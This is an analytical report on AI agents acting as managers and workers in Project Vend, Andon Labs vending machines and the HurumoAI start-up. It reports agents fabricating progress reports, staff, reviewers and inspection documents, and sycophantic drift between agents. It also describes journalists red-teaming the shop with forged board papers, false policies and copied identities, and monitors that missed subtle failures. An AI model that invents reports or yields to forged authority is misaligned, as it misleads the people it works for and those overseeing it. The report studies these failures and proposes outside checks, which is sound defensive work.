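Without such a comparison, the figures do not show whether the manager saved the shop money, cost it money or made no difference. Anthropic's judgement deserves some weight because its staff watched the agents every day and the company had no obvious reason to make its own model look like a poor chief executive. But that judgement covers only one manager, which ran on the same model as its worker. Anthropic itself thinks a more disciplined leader might have made the second phase more profitable.

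### What Anthropic credits instead

Anthropic counts requiring Claudius to follow procedures among the changes that made the most difference. In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer a request for a new product with a low price and an optimistic delivery time. In the second, its prompt told it to check both with its research tools before replying. Prices went up and waiting times got longer, but the quotes became more realistic. Anthropic compares this to the procedures and checklists that help employees in ordinary companies avoid mistakes others have already made.

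A procedure like this has two advantages over approval by a manager that runs on the same model. It makes the worker look up new facts, whereas a manager that only reads the worker's message reviews the facts the worker already had. It also takes place before the worker quotes the customer a price. If Claudius promises an item for $15 and Cash then discovers that it costs $20, the agents must either disappoint the customer or lose $5, and models that are eager to please may well choose the loss.

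Procedures can only prevent mistakes that somebody has anticipated. Cash researched prices before drafting the onion contract, and more careful research would only have produced a more precise version of the same bad deal. To catch the mistake, one of the agents would have had to ask what the shop stood to gain, or whether it should be making such contracts at all, which are the sort of questions a business might want a manager to ask.

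The inventory system now always showed Claudius what the shop had paid for each item, so Claudius no longer had to remember or look up the cost before setting a price. A manager could have used the same information to block sales below cost, but once the worker has it, the manager has fewer such sales to catch. Ordinary software could go further and reject any price below the recorded cost, even if a customer argued for an exception.

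Clothius, the merchandise agent, was a more successful addition than Cash. According to The Decoder, the popular branded stress balls earned a margin of more than 40%. Anthropic attributes Clothius's success partly to the clear separation of roles, which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drinks. Andon Labs also helped by buying a laser etching machine, since engraving tungsten cubes in-house made them much easier to sell at a profit.

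The shop's own branded hats were an exception, selling at a loss of about 50%, and Anthropic isn't entirely sure why they were so cheap. Cash's minimum margin, the manager's most important pricing rule, either failed for the hats or applied only to Claudius and left out the agent that made much of the merchandise. Neither specialisation nor the manager prevented this basic pricing error.

The success of Clothius suggests that an extra agent may be more useful when it takes over part of the work than when it reviews another agent's decisions. Backlund told Latent Space that Cash, running on a newer model, later took on its own share of the work too, managing new projects while Claudius handled daily requests.

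Firmer prompts eventually stopped some of Cash's bad habits, including the overnight conversations, and made Claudius less inclined to give unwise discounts. Those discounts were one of the main reasons for hiring a chief executive, so a business with the same problem could reasonably try giving its worker better instructions before paying for a second agent.

Anthropic's evidence for these measures has the same weakness as its evidence against the manager, because it introduced them in overlapping periods and gives no separate profit figure for any of them. The case for procedures and cost information is somewhat stronger because the link between the change and the result is direct and partly visible. When Claudius had to research its quotes, they rose. Any effect Cash had came through hundreds of approvals that nobody outside the project can examine.

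None of these changes removed the eagerness to please that Anthropic had seen in the first phase. Claudius became much better at dealing with customers who acted in good faith, but some who acted in bad faith could still easily take advantage of it. The agents also still relied heavily on people to deliver goods, stack shelves, and get them out of awkward situations with customers.

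## Message logs: praise, escalation and drift between manager and worker

Messages between a manager and its worker can show whether the manager asked for evidence or just agreed, which a count of approvals can't show. Andon Labs and Anthropic have published a few of these messages, and in most of them the manager and worker congratulate each other.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and technology companies. In the deployment where a chief executive agent supervised two worker agents, the agents wrote to each other at greater length and less professionally than they wrote to customers. Andon Labs calls this difference consistent but supports it with examples rather than figures.

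### The gym memberships

A customer suggested that the shop sell gym membership cards. A worker agent told the chief executive that it was already researching a partnership with a local gym. It listed what it still had to find out, including whom to contact and what day passes cost in bulk. In the same message, it wrote that the idea could bring in more than $500 a month "with zero risk" and promised a proposal within two hours.

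The chief executive repeated the $500 figure and the claim of zero risk, but left out the word "could" and called the plan an "EMPIRE TRANSFORMATION". It added that the same kind of partnership would work for other premium services. Both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

The worker's list suggests that the $500 came before the research. The list included no bulk price from the gym and no customers who wanted a pass except the one who had suggested the idea. The $500 also comes to $6,000 a year, a large sum for a business whose seven machines had together sold a little over $14,000 of goods since they opened. A manager that compared the two numbers might have asked how many passes the shop would have to sell and who would pay for any left over.

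The chief executive had agreed only to research and a proposal, so this was not yet a false approval. The worker may have come back two hours later with real prices and dropped the idea. But the manager had called the plan excellent before seeing any evidence, so it would have had to contradict itself to refuse the proposal.

### Waiting for refunds

The chief executive could escalate without any exchange with a worker. Once, customers were asking for refunds, which Andon Labs' staff paid by hand, and the staff did not respond for some time. In its written reasoning, the chief executive put the wait at a little over 30 minutes, called the situation a "NUCLEAR PAYMENT APOCALYPSE" and declared that the payment system no longer existed. The only facts in the passage were that one task was blocked and that nobody had answered.

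The agent wrote many notes and tasks in the same style, which Andon Labs describes as practically meaningless. A human manager might have listed the refunds the shop owed and told the customers when to expect them. Andon Labs also reports that, in extreme cases, the sense of urgency grows until agents stop using their tools efficiently.

Agents without a manager or co-worker have escalated too. In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business built by Andon Labs, one agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business but kept being charged a $2 daily fee. Petersson told Latent Space that the agent reported the fee to the FBI as cybercrime, and that its messages became more frantic when no reply came. The charge recurred every day, and nothing in the simulation could resolve the complaint.

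In The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, an earlier podcast interview, Backlund said the team had prompted a chief executive agent to build a "vending empire" and to be an "evil, super efficient CEO". If this was the same agent, it was partly following instructions when it used grand language about empire. The prompt does not so easily explain why it accepted an unresearched $500 figure or filled its task list with nonsense. Andon Labs also saw no agent take any power-seeking action.

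### Workers that never overruled their manager

In months of operation, Andon Labs' staff never saw a worker try to overrule or sidestep the chief executive. The company describes relations between its agents as surprisingly stable.

Andon Labs reports that its workers did not disobey, but it does not report how often they objected. A good employee can carry out a decision and still tell the manager that it is a mistake, so obedience alone does not show that the agents will catch each other's errors.

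The workers may have had little reason to disobey. In Project Vend, Seymour Cash granted most of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. In Backlund's discount case, Claudius argued with its manager on the customer's behalf and won, which made the shop more lenient. In the published messages, no worker stopped its manager from making a mistake. When Cash drafted the onion contract, Claudius raised no objection, and a member of Anthropic's staff had to step in.

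A simple test could show whether the lack of conflict between the agents reflects stability or a worker that fails to object. The experimenters could have the chief executive give a plainly wrong order, such as to sell a $15 item for $10, and see how the worker responds. A worker that points out the loss and waits for an answer is both obedient and useful. If it changes the price without comment, the lack of conflict is a weakness, because the worker passes the manager's errors on to customers.

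### "Eternal transcendence"

The overnight conversations in Project Vend escalated much further than the gym exchange. In the messages Anthropic published, Cash announced "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" after 12 hours and 47 minutes. It reported that the business had gone from nothing to $527 plus an "infinite pipeline" across four continents. Claudius quoted the announcement back, called it the absolute pinnacle of achievement and listed the same time, money and continents as "ultimate completion metrics". Its list added only that the agents had written 27 notes about the journey.

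The messages read like a business report, with a duration, a sum of money and a list of markets. The $527 was the easiest of these to check against the shop's records, but neither agent checks it in the published exchange. Nobody could check the claim of an infinite pipeline. Project Vend had machines in San Francisco, New York and London, which are on two continents, so the four continents in the messages must have included suppliers or hoped-for customers, if they referred to anything.

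In this exchange the manager, Cash, made the doubtful claims and the worker, Claudius, confirmed them. A business using Claudius's reply as a second opinion would have learnt little, because nearly all of the reply came from Cash's message.

### How a conversation drifts

A language model writes each reply by continuing the text in its context window, which includes its instructions and the latest message. If that message is full of capitals and praise, the reply is likely to contain more of both. The reply then becomes the latest message in the other agent's window, where it has the same effect.

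A small tendency can grow large in this way. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares it to having an AI copy a picture, then copy the copy, and so on, until a slight bias in each copy has turned the picture into a caricature. If each reply were 5% more enthusiastic than the message before it, nobody would notice the difference between two messages, but after 30 replies the enthusiasm would have more than quadrupled. Models that have learnt to please whoever they are talking to plausibly have such a tendency, and here both models had the same training.

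Outside facts can interrupt the process. A customer asking where her drinks are, a bank balance or a stock count gives the agents something else to write about. At night the office was presumably empty, so the agents had mostly each other's messages to respond to. During the refund crisis, the outside fact they lacked was an answer from the staff.

The scaffolding may also have kept the agents talking. In Vending-Bench, an agent that used no tool received an automatic message reminding it to continue its mission. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that this repetitive input might be one reason agents failed. Andon Labs built the first version of Project Vend from almost the same code. If the later version kept such reminders, neither agent could stop talking when it had nothing left to do. A chat about a company offsite also ran out of control at HurumoAI, a start-up staffed by AI agents.

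Notes can carry a mood or a false belief into later conversations. In Project Vend's first phase, Claudius became annoyed at Backlund's curt messages and began to claim it was human. It repeated the claim to customers and promised to meet one of them at the machine in a blue shirt and a red tie. This went on for about 36 hours, until Claudius wrote notes on a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. According to the notes, it had been compromised for April Fool's Day. It apologised to the customers and went back to normal. Petersson suspected the invented notes had cancelled out the earlier text, though he stressed that he was no expert.

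The 27 notes could also have carried the night's tone into the next morning, but only if the agents reread them. Backlund said that agents in Vending-Bench kept adding notes and almost never looked them up. Nobody has published a test of the notes' effect, or of any other step in this explanation, in Project Vend. The published messages fit the explanation well, but they are weaker evidence than an experiment that changed one step at a time.

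### Two copies of Claude with nothing to do

Anthropic ran an experiment on conversations of this kind outside a shop. In a footnote to its account of Project Vend, it compares the overnight messages to a "spiritual bliss attractor state" in the Claude 4 system card, the document on testing released with the model in 2025. An attractor is a state that conversations tend to reach from many different starting points.

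Anthropic had two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other with minimal instructions, such as telling them they had complete freedom. In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, about 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in 99.5% of them, about 54 times on average.

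Kyle Fish, the Anthropic researcher who set up these conversations, described the same sequence from philosophy to spirals of gratitude to bliss in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*. The gratitude stage is the most relevant to a business. In the gym exchange, both agents give the customer "major credit" and the manager praises the worker's "systematic excellence", though neither turns to mysticism. Agents at the gratitude stage still write messages that make sense, so a manager could go on approving requests.

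Unlike agents running a shop, the two copies in the experiment had no work to do. But Anthropic also saw the state in automated tests that gave the model a specific task or role. About 13% of those conversations reached it within 50 turns, so having a job does not fully prevent this kind of drift. The 13% is not an estimate for shops, because the tests were checking for misbehaviour and some of the tasks were harmful.

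When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns, usually before any spiritual talk began. A shop could apply this by closing the agent-to-agent channel once the agents have settled a question, and reopening it when something new comes in from a customer, an order or a member of staff.

Newer models drift differently. Anthropic ran 200 open-ended conversations of 30 turns with each of several models for the Claude Mythos Preview system card (April 2026) and classified how the conversations ended.

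| Model | How conversations ended | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | All-caps affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

The blissful all-caps messages stopped with the 4.5 generation of models. Anthropic credits firmer prompts with ending Project Vend's overnight conversations, but the shop's move to Sonnet 4.5 may also have helped.

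The newer models still lost direction when nobody gave them an objective. Some pairs invented a small task to do together but dropped it within a few turns. This quieter drift could be harder to notice in a business. A search for capital letters and spiral emoji would have found the conversation about eternal transcendence, but it would miss two polite agents who discuss the same order for an hour without placing it.

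### The founders' account a year later

Backlund told Latent Space in June 2026 that Cash and Claudius agreed with each other too much and, in long discussions, gradually approached the same view. Petersson, also speaking to Latent Space, hypothesized that both models were still helpful assistants underneath. However hard-nosed the team prompted Cash to be, it went back to behaving as it was trained to after hours of conversation with Claudius.

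If he is right, a manager can lose its independence long before its messages become strange, as Cash did in the discount case. Controlled experiments on sycophancy can measure this loss far better than a shop's messages.

Related failures also occur between agents that are not manager and worker. *Echoing* (2025) tested agents mainly as customers and sellers and found that some abandoned their role and adopted the other side's language or aims. Despite these lapses, 93% of conversations still counted as complete by the usual measures of success. Similarly, an AI manager in a shop could stop acting as a manager while customers still get answers and orders still go through. In the study, making agents declare their role at every turn reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

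Part of the problem may be how the scaffolding presents the conversation to each agent. *SPASM* (2026) compared two ways of feeding the history back to the models, with the same models and roles in each case. Joining all the messages produced substantial role-swapping, which the other method eliminated. A business whose AI manager has begun to sound like its worker could therefore check the scaffolding first. Both papers relied at least partly on language models to judge when an agent had lost its role, although *SPASM* also used human annotators.

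By June 2026, with a newer Sonnet model, Cash and Claudius had divided their work more clearly. Claudius was also less likely to quote prices that were too low, so Backlund thought it had less need for a strict manager. His account includes no figures, but it fits the theory that a manager has fewer errors to catch when its worker improves.

The clearer roles did not prevent every clash. A few weeks before the interview, while the agents were arranging a purchase, Cash told Claudius not to buy the item, saying it had full control of the situation. Claudius had already started to check out and read the message only after placing the order. It then cheerfully reported the purchase just below Cash's instruction. Cash replied that this was the third time Claudius had not followed its orders and that they would have to talk about Claudius's job.

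According to Backlund, the message arrived too late, so this was a timing problem, although it resembles the disobedience that Andon Labs had not seen in 2025. Software that let only one agent buy a given item would have helped where a sterner manager would not, because it would not depend on the worker reading a message in time.

### How often, and at what cost

Nobody has published how often the agents drifted. Petersson said only that the team "sometimes" woke up to find the agents had talked all night. The team once sorted all the messages by similarity and found a cluster that a language model labelled religious and existential, but the founders did not give its size. Andon Labs and Anthropic chose their published examples because they were striking, so they probably make drift look more common and extreme than it was.

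The monitoring may also have missed less obvious failures. Andon Labs had other language models watch the agents for obvious misbehaviour, and to save money it showed them only short, overlapping stretches of messages. It acknowledges that these monitors often could not tell whether an agent was telling the truth. Such a monitor would easily flag messages about a nuclear apocalypse, but it might treat "$500 a month with zero risk" as an ordinary forecast. Andon Labs periodically gave longer stretches to a reasoning model, and its staff skimmed some of the messages, but Backlund told Latent Space that they were probably still missing some things.

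The harm from drift is just as uncertain. The all-night conversations cost money to run, but the shop probably lost few sales while the office was empty. The greater risk is that the agents made worse decisions the next day because their context windows were full of celebration and held few facts about the stock. Anthropic could have tested this by clearing the agents' conversation on randomly chosen nights and checking whether the following days had fewer sales below cost, late orders and unanswered customers than other days.

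## Adversarial tests: forged authority and false chains of command

Customers sometimes misled the agents on purpose, and several of their best tricks relied on false claims of authority. Anthropic's staff spent months looking for weaknesses in Project Vend this way, a practice security researchers call red teaming. When their enthusiasm faded, Anthropic lent a machine to the *Wall Street Journal* so that people outside its control could try. The technology columnist Joanna Stern led the experiment, according to WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025).

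### Free goods at the Wall Street Journal

The reporters tested the set-ups from both phases of Project Vend, one with a lone shopkeeper and one with Seymour Cash as its chief executive. Wilkins's article for the news site Futurism, *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, introduces the two agents together. But in it Cash acts only after the goods have become free, so the first losses probably came from the version without a manager.

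Claudius started with $1,000 and instructions to make a profit by stocking popular products. At first a person had to approve its purchases, but later it could place orders of up to $80 by itself. Early on, it told one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions.

Then about 70 journalists got access to the Slack channel. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, needed some 140 messages to persuade Claudius to hold an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All", two hours when everything in the machine was free. Another journalist soon convinced it that charging for goods at any time was against the newspaper's policy, and prices dropped to zero. Claudius also ordered wine, a live fish and, after all, a PlayStation 5. According to Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies*, it gave away nearly all its stock within days, including the PlayStation, which it had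 bought for "marketing purposes".

Long had to persuade Claudius to accept the idea of an economic experiment, while her colleague simply cited a rule. Claudius probably could not look up the rule, which seemed to override its instructions to make a profit. False authority therefore worked on Claudius even without a hierarchy.

Cash then ended the free promotion and said it would wait for sales and monitor revenue. This is one of the clearest published cases of an AI manager correcting its worker. The correction came after the shop had given away much of its stock, but it could have prevented further losses if it had lasted.

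### The forged board papers

Long went back to Claudius with forged documents in which "the board" suspended Cash's power to make decisions and temporarily stopped all for-profit vending. Claudius, the worker Cash supervised, presumably passed them on to Cash. Cash resisted at first but eventually gave in, and Claudius made everything free again.

Blockworks describes a PDF, possibly from the same set, that purported to prove the shop was a public-benefit corporation whose mission was to bring fun and joy to the *Journal*'s employees. If Cash believed that, free snacks would have looked like a proper use of the company's money.

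The forged documents challenged Cash's right to refuse free drinks, rather than asking it to approve one. Without them, each journalist would have had to argue with a chief executive that had just cancelled a giveaway. Once Cash accepted the supposed board decision, it stopped refusing altogether. A manager with excellent judgement about prices would have been just as exposed if it believed the documents.

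Discussing the matter with Claudius could not have helped Cash much, because Claudius had seen the same papers and had no better way to check them. The two agents' errors on a good forgery are therefore likely to be almost perfectly correlated.

Blockworks also reports that Claudius agreed to replace its AI chief executive with a journalist. This claim needs better confirmation because Wilkins does not mention it and it closely resembles an episode in Anthropic's own office.

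The experiment ended after three weeks with Claudius about $1,000 in debt. If that means $1,000 below zero, the shop lost about $2,000 including its starting money. Neither account gives separate losses for the two versions, so readers can't tell whether Cash saved any money. Separate figures would not settle the question either, because the reporters had already practised on Claudius before they met Cash. A test in two newsrooms starting at the same time, one with a manager and one without, would have been fairer.

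According to Blockworks, Anthropic suggested instead that Claudius may have unravelled because its context window filled up. In that case, its instructions were competing with many messages from people who wanted free things, and the forged papers might have failed on the first day. An experimenter could test this by giving the same papers to a fresh pair of agents.

### An election, an invented board and a copied name

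Claudius accepted a false claim of authority before Cash became chief executive. When Andon Labs decided to add a manager to Project Vend, it asked Claudius to hold a vote on the new agent's name. Petersson told Latent Space that one person proposed "Jimmy Apples" and convinced Claudius that Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, had confirmed that every Apple employee supported it. Claudius gave the name 164,000 votes and called this revolutionary for democracy.

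In Anthropic's account, an employee called Mihir suggested the name "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it, and then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive of the business. Petersson instead remembers the winner telling Claudius outright that the vote was about who would do the job, and bringing in friends to support him. Anthropic says the project's overseers had to take back control, while Petersson says the human chief executive resigned the next day.

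Claudius accepted votes that it had not counted and lost track of what people were voting on. Cash was not yet in office, so it was not to blame for either mistake. But Claudius could give away the chief executive's post only because the shop had one.

Sometimes the agent itself invents the authority. Andon Labs mentions an agent that created its own board of directors and appointed a trusted customer as chairman, but does not say whether the customer suggested this or used the title for anything. An agent might then treat the chairman's requests as orders, even though the chairman is still a customer who wants low prices.

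The agents were also bad at judging whom to trust. A customer had asked one of them to include trust and business scores in every message. The agent gave the customer who bought $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 a 10 out of 10 on both. Andon Labs thought the agent gave the scores far more weight than profit.

Another agent, which ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, invented a chain of command to reassure a customer. When Petersson asked who made sure that prices were fair to everyone, the agent described a nonexistent pricing and finance team in which at least two people reviewed every price change. He asked for their names. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it had none and should not fabricate any, and then it made up four.

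An agent on the same model also produced false paperwork. When asked for a monthly safety inspection report that did not exist, it supplied a link and a summary with an inspection date and findings. A manager that becomes suspicious and asks its worker for documents may therefore get a second forgery from the worker.

The copied Slack profile was enough to get customers a promise of $5 MacBooks, without any document, because the agent saw only users' names. Real employees gave orders through the same channel. When Backlund questioned an agent about its supposed Amazon tool, he wrote that the details could be sensitive but that he authorised it to share them, and it answered. An agent that saw only names would have had no reason to treat that message differently if it had come from an impostor with a copied profile.

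### Why a higher office helps an impostor

In these cases, the agents received claims of authority as text, alongside ordinary requests for snacks, and text alone can't prove its sender's authority. A human manager who received a strange order from the board would probably know who the directors were and could phone one. She would also notice that the person who sent the order stood to get free snacks from it. The published accounts describe no tool that let Claudius or Cash look up the company's officers, so they could only judge whether the documents sounded right, and anyone with a language model can now write documents that do.

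Adding an AI chief executive like Cash lets impostors pose as the chief executive or as someone above it. Either role is more useful to an impostor than a customer's sad story, because it carries the power to change the rules for every sale. Putting another AI manager above Cash would not solve this, since an impostor could then pose as that manager's superior. The chain of command has to end in something that no message can change, such as a permission setting that only the operator controls.

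This does not show that a shop with a manager is easier to defraud overall. The *Journal*'s goods were already free when Cash intervened, and an impostor who has to deceive two agents may sometimes fail with one of them. The second agent adds the least protection when a single document deceives both.

### Checks outside the conversation

An outside check could have stopped each of these frauds at a particular step.

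| Case | Step to check | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Supposed *Journal* policy against charging | Before Claudius changed the prices | A minimum price in the software, or a question to the operator |
| Forged board papers | Before Cash gave up its powers | Permissions that only the operator can change |
| Mistaken election | When Claudius counted votes and announced the winner | One vote per account, and a chief executive named in the settings |
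| Invented board | When the agent appointed a chairman | A list of officers that the agent cannot edit |
| Copied Slack name | When the message arrived | The account's unique identifier as well as its name |
| $5 MacBooks | Before anyone paid for them | Human approval of the purchase, which did stop the order |

The human check on the MacBooks worked even though the agent had already believed the impostor. The person approving the purchase only had to see that the shop was about to buy expensive laptops and resell them for $5, not spot the copied profile. Andon Labs said better foresight could easily have prevented the incident, but that it would keep people in charge of high-stakes actions because it could not predict every flaw.

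Requiring approval for purchases would have helped much less in the *Journal*'s case, because the shop can give away goods already in the machine, such as a bag of chips, without buying anything. A price floor in the software would protect those goods, provided that neither Claudius nor Cash could lower it.

A PlayStation costs several times the $80 that Claudius could eventually spend without approval, so a person presumably approved the purchase, unless the limit failed. People running an experiment may approve a silly order to see what happens next, but a business that relies on human approval needs approvers who are willing to refuse.

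Outside checks take time, but claims that change who is in charge should be rare, so an agent could check those claims and handle ordinary requests alone. In Project Vend, Cash could contact human staff through Slack. If the *Journal*'s version had the same link, Cash could have asked whether any board had suspended it. The question would have to go to a contact fixed in its settings, since forged documents can include a forged address for enquiries.

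### How often impostors succeed

The success rate of these attempts can't be calculated from the published cases, because Andon Labs and Anthropic published only a few successes and selected them for being interesting. Andon Labs reports that on most days people tried several times to trick the agents at every deployment. Even two attempts a day would be about 60 a month at a single site, and the agents may have refused nearly all the unpublished ones.

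Even a low success rate would be a problem for a shop with persistent customers. If each of 60 independent attempts had a 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 45% of the time. Ordinary shoppers would probably try less often than AI researchers and journalists, and Andon Labs accepts that its choice of sites sacrifices some realism. But its testers wanted people to hear about their tricks, whereas a thief would keep quiet and repeat one that worked.

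The models in these cases date from 2025, and a test in 2026 went better. Before a conference in Arizona, roughly 25 editors and reporters at *Fortune* magazine tried to make Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for the attendees, fail. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Vendo refused requests for firearms, edible insects and marijuana. It also rejected a fake letter on hotel letterhead, written by Claude at one editor's request, that named senior *Fortune* staff and told Vendo to treat the request as officially approved.

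This result is encouraging, but the test differed from the *Journal*'s. Petersson was relieved at how hard it had been to get illegal goods, which suggests that Vendo may have refused because of what was requested, not because it doubted the letter. A forged order to sell legal snacks at a loss would distinguish between these explanations. Fortune's *We Let AI Run a Vending Machine for our Trip to Arizona* (2026), a video about the same test, says that Claude powers Andon Labs' technology but doesn't specify the version. Neither account mentions a manager above Vendo, so the test provides no evidence about whether a newer chief executive agent would resist a false board.

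Blockworks reported that Andon Labs saw no need to rerun its real-world vending tests because running the machines had become too easy for current models. Andon Labs based this on simulations in which the models found good suppliers and made money. Those skills would not help Cash determine whether a board existed. Vendo still had trouble with its records when dozens of requests arrived at once. It recorded items as bought when it hadn't bought them, then ordered everything the night before the conference.

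One *Fortune* employee asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a person, and Vendo refused. If the employee had no authority over Vendo, the refusal was correct. But an agent that refuses everyone it cannot identify will also refuse its real owner, so a business needs a way to verify who is giving an order as well as a model that is harder to fool.

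## Other live businesses with AI managers

In Project Vend, the AI manager dealt mostly with small sales, where a bad decision usually cost a few dollars. Other businesses have given AI managers longer projects and human staff. The journalist Evan Ratliff founded one of them, HurumoAI, in the summer of 2025 and staffed it with agents to see what such a company would be like. Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, and in September 2026 it began offering its software to other businesses.

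### The managers at HurumoAI

HurumoAI had five agents. Kyle was the chief executive, Megan ran marketing and sales, Ash was the chief technology officer, Jennifer headed human resources, and Tyler was a sales associate, though he had almost nothing to sell. Ratliff called himself the silent co-founder. The agents could use email, Slack and the phone, and each had its own memory. Their main project was Sloth Surf, an app that browses the internet aimlessly for people who should be working, then emails them a summary.

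The agents' titles formed a hierarchy, but this produced little supervision. In an episode of his podcast *Shell Game*, transcribed in StationLM's *The Startup Chronicles* (2025), Ratliff says the agents typically did nothing until an email, message or call prompted them. He eventually set up calendar invitations to make them start work and check in with each other. A human chief executive might notice that a project has gone quiet and ask why, but Kyle could do so only if something prompted it, and a silent worker would not send a prompt.

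### A progress report with invented staff

Ash phoned Ratliff with an update on Sloth Surf. It said that user testing had finished the previous Friday with very positive feedback, that a colleague called Alex had improved the app's performance on phones by about 40% in a day, and that marketing materials from Sarah needed review by Thursday. Neither Alex nor Sarah existed. Ratliff replied that there had been no real user testing and that the app had no back end, the part of the software that runs on a server. Ash then admitted that it had no current information about the app, and it later emailed an unprompted apology.

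Ash, the chief technology officer, gave a false report about the app and praised a staff member who didn't exist, even though it was the agent best placed to catch such a report. Ash also claimed to have just spoken to Megan about the project. Ash may have invented that conversation too, but if it took place, Megan either didn't hear the false claims or didn't correct them.

Ratliff caught the false report because he knew what the company had built. He had already tried telling the agents to state only facts in their memory, but they kept making things up. According to Ratliff, Ash's memory contained the truth about Alex and Sarah, but Ash failed to retrieve it. Another agent could have caught the false report only by checking the code or the test results, because the report was plausible and detailed.

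In Ratliff's accounts, he challenges the fabrications himself, and the senior agents do not. The closest example of an agent doing so comes from a podcast that Kyle and Megan recorded about the company. Kyle promised to reveal the product the following week, then immediately named it. Megan pointed out the mistake at once and told the rest of the team on Slack. But Kyle, the chief executive, had revealed something true too early, and a colleague caught the mistake, so this was not a manager catching a fabrication.

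Megan could spot the slip because the promise and the name were in the same conversation. Elsewhere in the podcast, Megan described a past career in growth marketing and at a financial technology start-up, and Kyle encouraged it to go on. Agents may therefore be good at noticing when a colleague contradicts itself but still miss a false claim that has to be checked outside the conversation, as most claims in progress reports do.

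In another podcast interview, Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff estimated that about 10% of what his agents told him was completely made up. This was an impression rather than a count. If each statement had an independent 10% chance of being false, a report with ten statements would contain at least one fabrication about 65% of the time. Fabrications probably come in clusters, as in Ash's call, so fewer reports would be affected but some would be almost entirely false.

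These fabrications made more work for Ratliff, the only person in the company. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, describes how he constantly had to verify whether the agents' work was real. A working management layer would have done some of that checking.

### Inventions that become records

Some of HurumoAI's fabrications lasted because the agents' memories preserved them. Ratliff explained how this happened in Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), also a podcast interview. He had given Kyle only a basic role as someone in the start-up world. When he asked about its background, Kyle said it had gone to Stanford and worked at two earlier start-ups. The system recorded the conversation in a document called Kyle's memory, which Kyle consulted in later conversations. Kyle then repeated the story, and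 the system recorded each repetition too. By February 2026, Ratliff thought the document was about 300 pages long.

An AI agent that falsely claims a university degree does little harm, but Kyle also claimed that the company had raised a seven-figure investment. Suppose Kyle had told Megan about this money, and Ash had later asked Megan to confirm it before spending some. Megan's memory would contain Kyle's claim, so Megan might well say yes. Kyle and Megan would then agree about the investment even if they ran on different models, because Megan's information came from Kyle.

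Outsiders could exploit the same weakness. Ratliff found that his agents reliably fell for people who pretended to know them. If someone reminded Kyle of a trip they had taken together, Kyle would claim to remember it and add details, and the trip would then enter Kyle's memory. An impostor could later point to that record as evidence of a real relationship.

Memory files are useful for finding out what an agent has claimed, but they are poor evidence that the claim is true, so a manager also needs some records that agents can't create just by talking. The company's bank balance would have shown whether it had received the investment, and the app's code would have shown whether Alex had improved anything.

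### The offsite and the job candidate

HurumoAI's managers also failed to stop work that nobody wanted. Ratliff once joked about a company offsite. According to Rock-Torcivia, the agents then exchanged more than 150 messages in two hours about venues and dates, using up $30 of credit before Ratliff shut them down. This was cheap compared with a human meeting, but the trip was pointless because the agents had no bodies. Neither the chief executive nor the head of human resources stopped the planning.

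A sterner chief executive might not have helped, because each agent's message prompted the others to reply, and an order to stop could have set off another round. Ratliff later had more success with instructions that limited each agent to one or two contributions per conversation. This limit does not require any agent to recognise that the discussion has become useless.

Kyle also interfered in a colleague's work. Jennifer was managing the search for a human intern, but a candidate found Kyle's email address on the company's website and wrote to it, and Kyle phoned the candidate without authorisation. Ratliff was mortified but blamed himself, because he had set Kyle up and had not expected applicants to contact it directly. Kyle's role as chief executive also contributed to the mistake, because candidates have good reason to write to a chief executive and an agent in that role may treat hiring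 as part of its job.

The company had some successes. Kyle could compile a list of several hundred investors and send each a tailored email within about 15 minutes, although some of the addresses were wrong. With clear structure, the agents produced a working prototype of the app within three months. These successes came from agents doing well-defined tasks, and Ratliff's accounts contain no evidence that they depended on one agent supervising another.

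HurumoAI is weak evidence about AI managers in general. It was a single company, and Ratliff needed material for a podcast, so he had good reason to tell the funniest stories. He also told Clearer Thinking that outsiders can't judge an agent's behaviour without seeing its full prompt, because small changes in wording can have large effects. He was thinking partly of Anthropic's vending machine, but the same applies to his own agents, which he had prompted to play start-up employees. The false progress report is stronger evidence than most of his stories because he had explicitly told the agents not to invent facts.

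### AI managers with human staff

HurumoAI eventually hired an intern, Julia, who knew from the start that an AI agent, Megan, would supervise her. Ratliff told Scientific American that this went poorly. The agents often forgot that they had given Julia a task, so they could not follow up or check whether her work met their standards. Jennifer once sent her 11 Slack messages in a minute to ask how things were going. Megan dismissed Julia by voicemail and then contacted her on Slack as if Julia still worked there.

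Megan made a severe decision and then acted as if it had never happened, so its behaviour was neither strict nor lenient. Keeping track of its own decisions is as important for a manager as making good ones, especially when the worker has a better memory than the manager.

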